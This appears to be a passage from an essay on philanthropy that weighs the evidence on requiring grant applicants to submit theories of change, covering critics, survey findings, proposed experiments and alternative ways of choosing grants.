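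Copying also requires someone to publish the lessons. Brest concedes that most foundations don't keep an organized record of what they have learned, even for themselves, that there are few good ways to share it, and that nobody likes to admit a failure. Requiring more documents from applicants solves none of these problems. Funders would have to publish their own reasoning and results, as Nottingham wanted the large AI safety funders to do.

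### The 2026 reply to the critics

Some early supporters of theories of change later grew doubtful. In *The best evidence yet on how Theories of Change are being used* (2014), Duncan Green, who writes about aid on an Oxfam blog, recalled wondering whether they would turn into a form-filling exercise, as the logframe had. By the time of *The Hidden Life of Theories of Change* (2020), he had seen a tool for imagination and experiment become a "logframe on steroids." *From thinking to ticking* (Wong, 2025) describes the same problem in English universities, whose regulator has put new emphasis on evaluation. Staff may fill in a theory of change without examining its assumptions or explaining how the change is supposed to happen.

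Vogel, Wood and Aston defend theories of change in *Countering Misunderstanding and Misuses of Theories of Change*, which the Institute of Development Studies published in May 2026. The paper grew out of debates held by the British foreign ministry and the UK Evaluation Society. It gives three reasons why the practice may have disappointed people. Some misunderstand what a theory of change is, some misuse it, and many show "a poverty of imagination" about what it could be. To answer the complaint that good practice costs too much, the paper applies its principles to three cases: one with tight constraints, a more typical one, and a novel one. It concludes that people have to balance rigor against how they intend to use the theory.

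This is a good defense of the tool. Evaluators don't give up randomized trials just because some researchers run them badly, and the same reasoning applies here. But it is a weaker defense of requiring applicants to use the tool. If most of them fill in the boxes for show, that is a drawback of the requirement, even though each of them is misusing the tool.

Funders can reduce that drawback by rewarding applicants who admit doubts and by letting grantees change the theory without asking permission. If they can't do this, they may do better to ask for less. Sarah Chapman and colleagues, who studied large research programs for developing countries, found that theories without much detail could still help people in different projects communicate. They think a simple theory may be better than a complicated, half-completed one when funding and reporting cycles leave no room for learning. But a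 funder who accepts a simple theory should not later treat it as evidence that the plan will work.

### What researchers have counted

To judge how much of this debate reflects typical practice, we need to know how funders and evaluators use theories of change. Morris (2004) surveyed top US foundations for a master's thesis, *A Survey of Theories of Change within Philanthropy*. Only 54 percent were familiar with the term, and those that knew it did not agree on what it meant. Yet 86 percent said they used at least one of five theories of change listed by the scholar Peter Frumkin, and the most common answer was all five. The 86 percent figure shows that foundations recognized their work in Frumkin's categories, but not that they had written out a chain of steps.

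By 2011 the idea was more familiar. *Data Point* (Brock 2012) reports a Center for Effective Philanthropy survey of chief executives whose foundations gave away at least $5 million a year. Of these, 29 percent used a logic model or theory of change to guide all their work, 40 percent used one for some of it, and 31 percent did not use one. Assessing their foundation's effectiveness was a high priority for 80 percent of the users and about 60 percent of the others. The tools may encourage foundations to assess themselves, or foundations that already care about assessment may be more likely to adopt the tools. The survey covered the foundations' own planning, not what they required of applicants.

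Coryn and colleagues (2011) reviewed 45 theory-driven evaluations from a twenty-year period. According to a later review, they found that evaluators did not use the theory in any meaningful way to choose their questions or to plan and interpret the work.

That later review, *Using theory of change to design and evaluate public health interventions* (Breuer, Lee and colleagues, 2016), covers 62 papers and reports published between 1999 and 2013. Of these, 44 showed or described the theory itself. Forty of the 44 included the long-term change and 33 included the steps toward it, but only seven included any assumptions and only four included indicators. Of all 62, only two explicitly described using the theory to choose indicators for monitoring a program while it was running, and four identified a point where the theory had failed.

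Breuer and colleagues concluded that many teams had developed their theories superficially, though some may have done more than they reported because journals limit the length of papers. Most of the papers left out assumptions and indicators, which Brest's second and third claims depend on. It is hard to find a weak link in a theory without knowing its assumptions, or to test that link without indicators.

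None of these four studies compares grants made with the requirement to grants made without it, so they can't show whether the requirement leads to better grants. A foundation could test this by requiring a theory of change from a randomly chosen half of its applicants, then tracking the results of the grants it makes to each half. It would need many grants, because with only 20 projects in each group, luck could easily explain why 13 succeeded in one and 10 in the other.

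A foundation could more cheaply test whether theories of change help reviewers by using old proposals whose results it already knows. Reviewers who don't know the results would read the proposals, half of which would include a theory of change, and predict which projects had succeeded. If the theories help reviewers find weak links, their predictions should be more accurate for that half. If reviewers are more confident about that half but no more accurate, the theories are persuading them without improving their judgment.

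### Other ways to choose grants

Funders who drop the requirement still need a way to choose grantees. They can rely on an applicant's track record, estimate how much good each dollar will do, or give an organization they trust general support, which is money it can spend as it likes.

| Approach | Where it works best | Where it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of change | A new plan with several uncertain steps | The story is convincing but nobody tests it |
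| Track record | Repeating work whose results people can observe | The organization is new, or its past success was luck |
| Cost-effectiveness estimate | Programs with good evidence and a common measure of benefit | The key numbers are guesses |
| General support | A capable organization that must react quickly to events | The organization drifts away from the funder's goal |

A track record is most useful when the next project resembles the last one. A vaccination charity that has reached 90 percent of the children in ten districts will probably do the same in an eleventh, and the funder would gain little from another theory-of-change diagram. Bill Somerville, a progressive grantmaker, argued that funders should trust good community leaders without asking for theories or formal evaluations, and he strongly believed that he could recognize such leaders. Brest's reply about the square root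 applies here, because a funder can confirm that a leader is respected and hardworking much more easily than that the leader's work helps. Requiring a track record also favors existing organizations and would rule out most of the founders Project Tailwind is looking for.

A funder that uses a *cost-effectiveness estimate* still needs a theory of change, because the estimate puts numbers on the theory's steps. Suppose a $400,000 program would vaccinate 20,000 children, and earlier research suggests that it prevents one death for every 1,000 vaccinated. It would prevent 20 deaths, at $20,000 each. Another group wants $400,000 to campaign for a safety law. The campaign could have a 1 to 10 percent chance of causing the law to pass, and the law could prevent 100 to 1,000 deaths. The expected benefit is then between 1 and 100 deaths prevented, at between $400,000 and $4,000 each. The funder can't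 tell which grant is better until it narrows that range, and a written theory at least shows which two numbers to investigate.

*General support* is a way of paying for work more than a way of choosing it, so a funder can combine it with any of the other approaches. New Profit, a fund that invests in social entrepreneurs, provides money and strategic help for growth. Jeff Berndt, one of its partners, wrote that New Profit had decided not to become an expert in any subject because entrepreneurs understand the problems better. But he also wrote that its role was to identify the best solutions, and Brest pointed out that doing so requires some view about what works.

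Brest's treatment of California Forward suggests that funders of advocacy groups and research institutes should ask for the reasoning before the first grant, mainly to find out whether the leaders have thought about the difficult steps. They should then let the leaders spend the money as events require and, when the grant comes up for renewal, ask what they changed and why. A small charity that wants $20,000 to repeat something that already works should not have to do any of this.
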